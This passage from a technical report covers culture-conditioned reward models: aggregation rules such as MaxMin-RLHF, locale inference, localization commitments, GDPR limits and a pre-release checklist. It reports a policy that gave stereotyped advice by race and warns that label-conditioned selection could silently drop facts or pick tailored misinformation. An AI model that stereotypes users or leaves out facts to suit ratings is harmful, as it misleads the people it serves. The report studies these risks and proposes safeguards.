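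Demir and colleagues tried softer limits during training. One penalized differences between the policy's next-word probabilities for a white user and a Black user. It kept multiple-choice answers similar, but long answers still differed. When asked about saving money, the policy suggested diversifying income only to the white user, and suggested mentors and church programmes only to the Black user.

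They also tried averaging each answer's scores under the two prompts, but then an answer that scores 10 and 2 beats one that scores 5 and 5. The best method compares the average score of answers written for each group, with both sets scored under the same prompt. This method slowed the growth of differences but did not stop it.

The developer can use the reversal test to set the limit $\kappa$ for each topic, raising it where most of the label's reversals turn out to be real. For arithmetic or spelling, $\kappa$ should be zero.

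## Using the model in training and in a product

A developer who has tested a reward model and limited its label still has to decide how to use its scores. The developer can use them to choose an answer at response time, to train a policy that receives the label, or to train a single policy for all users.

### Picking answers while the user waits

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest use of the reward model to undo. The policy never receives the label, so a developer who finds stereotyped answers in one country can switch off that country's label the same day.

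Best-of-n sampling can only pick from what the policy writes. If the policy writes in the style a country prefers 5% of the time, four samples contain at least one such answer in 19% of cases, and sixteen samples in 56%. Countries whose preferences are furthest from the policy's usual style therefore gain least. Asking the policy for several deliberately different answers at once, as Community Alignment did, should narrow the gap.

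### A policy that receives the label

In training, the developer puts the same label in the policy's prompt and in the reward model's input. Yuan and colleagues' CRISP policies learned from scenes that name their culture, which is equivalent. Each prompt should appear under several labels, including "country unknown", or the policy may infer the country from the topic.

Users belong to several groups at once, such as a country, a language and an age band. With $K$ overlapping groups there can be up to $2^K$ combinations, too many to train a policy for each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy from one comparison per user and prove that, within every named group, no fixed mix of answers would beat it by much. The error for a group is larger when the data include fewer of its members. For a country that supplies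 1% of the users, it is about ten times the error for the whole population.

They also bound "distortion", the benefit a group would get from its best fixed mix of answers divided by the benefit it gets from the policy. As the data grow, the bound approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. At $\beta = 2$ the bound is 1.31, and at $\beta = 4$ it is 2.07. Greater reliability makes the bound worse because a rater who always picks the better answer gives no hint of how much better it is. No method can improve on this bound when the labels carry no information about preferences. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, though, the distortion approaches 1, so a label is worth most for the groups that agree among themselves.

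In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method without groups. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer, so the result is better evidence for the mathematics than for the size of the gain in a chatbot.

### One policy for everyone

Some products can't use a culture label. An airline may send one standard apology to all its passengers, and a company that publishes a model's weights doesn't know who will run it. Pooling the ratings still leaves the question of whose preferences count, because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, pooling applies an implicit rule for combining preferences.

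The two best-known explicit rules are to maximize the average score over users and to maximize the score of the worst-off group. Suppose 80% of the airline's passengers come from country A and 20% from country B. The table shows scores for three new apologies relative to the current one, so a score of 2 means that 88% of a country's passengers would prefer the new apology.

| New apology | Score in A | Score in B | Average over passengers | Worst-off country |
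|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.40 | −1.0 |
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| Formal | −0.5 | 1.8 | −0.04 | −0.5 |

Choosing by the average gives the informal apology, although 73% of passengers in country B prefer the old one. Choosing by the worst-off rule gives the neutral apology, which about two thirds of passengers in each country prefer to the old one.

The worst-off rule compares score levels between countries, but preference pairs don't determine those levels. Adding 3 to all of B's scores changes no predicted choice in B, but the informal apology's lowest score across countries becomes 2.0 and the neutral one's becomes 0.8, so the rule now picks the informal apology. The average rule isn't affected, since every apology's average rises by 0.6. Measuring all scores from one reference text, as the table does, fixes the levels, but a different reference text could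 change the winner.

### MaxMin-RLHF and its successors

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought the worst-off rule into RLHF. The method needs no group labels because it assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters and repeats. Before each policy update, it finds the group with the lowest score and trains the policy on that group's reward model alone.

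In the larger MaxMin-RLHF experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with conflicting tastes. A single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. GPT-4 also judged the finished policies by each group's taste. A policy trained on the single reward model from the unequal groups beat the starting model only 45 to 46% of the time by the minority's taste. MaxMin-RLHF raised that to 56 to 60% with no loss for the majority. Each figure rests on about 50 prompts, but the gap appeared in all three pairs of groups tested.

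The method struggles when the worst-off group is also small, because that group's reward model has little training data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) find that this happens when the group supplies less than roughly 20% of the data. They keep the worst-off rule but build the groups' heads on a shared layer, as LoRe does for individual users. They tested this on school mathematics problems, where a simulated majority wanted short correct solutions and a simulated minority wanted long, step-by-step ones. The table shows how well the answers suited the minority. With perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences, the score was 0.415.

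| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | With a shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer does much better at shares of 10% and below, and worse above that. On a second task, writing film reviews, it did better at every share from 1% to 20%. Both tasks favour it somewhat, since the researchers gave the two groups a shared taste. But a developer with 20 countries of equal size has only 5% of the data from each, so separate reward models are probably too noisy to decide which country is worst off.

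Training only on the worst-off group has another drawback. *APPA* (2026) warns that it discards every other group's reward at each step and can stall once the worst group improves. Its alternative gives every group some weight, and more to groups that have fallen behind. It builds on a log-sum-exp, which in its simplest form combines the groups' scores $r_g$ with population shares $w_g$ as

$$r = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln \sum_g w_g\, e^{-\alpha r_g}$$

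This is the average when $\alpha$ is near 0 and the worst-off group's score when $\alpha$ is very large. In the airline example, the choice switches from informal to neutral at an $\alpha$ of about 0.7.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared such an adaptive rule with using the average, minimum or maximum of the groups' scores. The adaptive rule served the worst-off group better than averaging did, with similar or better fairness. Training on the maximum could raise the average score at the expense of marginalized groups. The fairness index in both papers equals 1 when all groups receive identical rewards, so a policy that served every group equally badly would also score 1. Developers should therefore report the worst-off group's score alongside the index.

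*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) takes another approach, aligning the model with each group in proportion to its share of the population. For a product with one standard text, a simpler compromise may be enough, which is to choose the text with the best average among those that no country's majority likes less than the current one. In the example, only the neutral apology meets this condition.

### Finding out the locale

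Both a label-conditioned policy and best-of-N with a label need a locale for each user, and every source of locales has its own errors.

| Source | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The user states it | Few people fill in the field, and they forget to change it when they move |
| Account settings | Many people leave the interface in English, and a bank card may come from a former country of residence |
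| Language of the prompt | One language covers many countries, and people write in a second language or paste in foreign text |
| Network address | Travellers, private networks (VPNs) and company networks appear in the wrong country |

A network address shows where a device connects to the internet. For a diner from Niger in an American restaurant, that location is useful to a norm model, which predicts what is appropriate there, but not to a preference model, which predicts what the diner would like. Whatever the user writes in the conversation should override the network address and any other source used to infer the user's culture.

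When the evidence is uncertain, the developer can weight each locale's score by its probability $P(c)$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_c P(c)\; r(x,y,c)$$

Suppose a Spanish prompt comes from Mexico with probability 55% and from Spain with probability 45%. A formal answer scores 0.3 higher than an informal one under Mexico's label and 1.2 lower under Spain's. Treating the user as Mexican would return the formal answer. Weighting the two gaps by these probabilities gives $0.55 \times 0.3 - 0.45 \times 1.2 = -0.38$, which returns the informal answer. That is the better choice here, because 58% of the people who might have sent this prompt prefer it.

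One extreme score can distort an average across locales. If the formal answer leads by 0.4 in a locale with 90% probability and trails by 5 in a locale with 10%, the weighted gap is −0.14, even though a predicted 54% of the possible users prefer the formal answer. A gap of 5 means only that almost everyone in the second locale prefers the other answer, and a reward model with few ratings may have exaggerated it. Averaging the predicted shares, $\sum_c P(c)\,\sigma(\Delta_c)$, where $\Delta_c$ is the score gap in locale $c$, avoids this distortion.

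Unlike the "country unknown" label, the mixture has probabilities that can be matched to the product's actual users and changed without retraining. But it takes more compute, since scoring 16 answers under five locales takes 80 runs of the reward model instead of 16. If the likely locales strongly favour different answers and none is much more probable than the others, the assistant should ask the user which locale applies.

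### What should stay the same everywhere

The emergency number, the legal drinking age and the usual tip differ between countries, so a good answer gives the right one for the place. An answer about whether a vaccine works should be the same in every country, because the facts are the same. The hard cases fall between these two kinds of question, and concern which facts an answer includes and how much space it gives them.

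In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), OpenAI promises that localization in consumer products such as ChatGPT "may affect language or tone" but cannot change the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit information, it will say in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT will also identify any information that it adds.

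OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) sets out the rules behind this. It sorts instructions into five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localization may override only guideline-level instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. Some limits apply to every deployment, including a ban on using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or targeted manipulation. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow the localization rule but doesn't require it.

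In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, added guidance on personalization and removed most of the detailed style guidance, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Anyone relying on the wording of the localization rule should check the current edition.

A culture-conditioned reward model could break the rule on facts without anyone intending it. If raters in a country prefer answers that leave out a famine or a massacre, best-of-N will return those answers, and no notice will appear because no legal rule removed anything. The developer therefore needs a check on facts that doesn't use the label. The developer can discard candidates that fail this check before the label-conditioned scores rank the rest, or list the factual claims in the answers chosen under each label and look for claims that disappear under one of them. Omissions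 required by law should come from explicit rules that trigger the notice, and the reward model should never learn them from ratings.

### Who decides

OpenAI makes the decisions about its own products, within the law, and governments increasingly negotiate with it. The OpenAI for Countries programme aims for 10 projects with individual countries or regions in its first phase. A pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia incorporates the local curriculum. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version for the United Arab Emirates adapted to the local dialect, culture and laws.

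The exception for legal compliance matters most in such projects, because a government that wants a topic left out can pass a law requiring it. The remaining safeguard is then to tell users that something has been left out, which is better than removing it silently but doesn't give them the information. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's consumer commitments would cover a version that a local partner runs.

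OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that training models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But setting limits on localization already requires some judgments of this kind, because somebody has to decide which preferences count as tone and which as substance. The public has had a small part in this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that input from its Collective Alignment project, the source of the CoVal ratings, contributed to changes in September 2025. For a single country's label, a panel that includes the country's minorities would be a better judge than either OpenAI or the government.

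### Inferring ethnic origin and religion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how a product may determine which locale to use. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs", with some exceptions. The exception that best suits a chatbot is the user's explicit consent for a specified purpose, which the user can withdraw at any time.

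Country of residence and language aren't on the list. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, in a case where a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A system that combines a surname, a dialect and questions about Ramadan into a cultural profile is therefore probably processing data on religion or ethnic origin, even if the database has no field for either and the guess is wrong.

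For a culture-conditioned reward model, this makes a stated country much safer to use than an inferred group. A profile like those in CuMA, which can include a person's religion, would need explicit consent, as would a vector learned from a user's history if it sorts people by faith. The same article requires a developer to get consent to record the religion of raters in the EU. Users also have the right to correct inaccurate data about them and to object to profiling that rests on the company's "legitimate interests", so the product needs a visible field where they can change or remove the assumed locale. Brazil's data protection law also treats ethnic origin and religious belief as sensitive data.

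### The same scores can serve propaganda

Oh and colleagues warn that the ability to steer a model toward a community's preferences could also "produce regionally tailored persuasion or misinformation". A misinformation campaign could have any language model write a hundred versions of a false story and keep the one the reward model scores highest under a country's label, without training a policy.

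The data are cheap, since paying PRISM's Chilean participants at its rates would cost about £660. However, the resulting models are weak, and people can like a chatbot's answer without believing it. The risk will grow with better data, particularly ratings of political messages. Developers can reduce it by keeping country-labelled scores on political topics out of public interfaces and by limiting how many texts one customer can score. They can also consider this use before publishing a reward model's weights, which they can't withdraw afterwards.

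### Before release

1. Start with best-of-N, which the developer can switch off by country, and move the label into the policy's training only after users' ratings confirm the gain.
2. If one policy serves everyone, write down the rule that combines countries' scores, the reference text that sets their levels, and the worst-off country's result.
3. Let users see, change and delete the assumed locale, and let the conversation override it.
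4. For uncertain locales, average over the likely ones, and ask the user when they strongly disagree.
5. Compare the facts in answers chosen under every label, and apply safety rules that no label can loosen.
6. Make each legally required omission an explicit rule with a notice to the user.
7. Remove any input that reveals religion or ethnic origin unless the user has explicitly agreed to it.
8. Decide who may query the scores, and on which topics.
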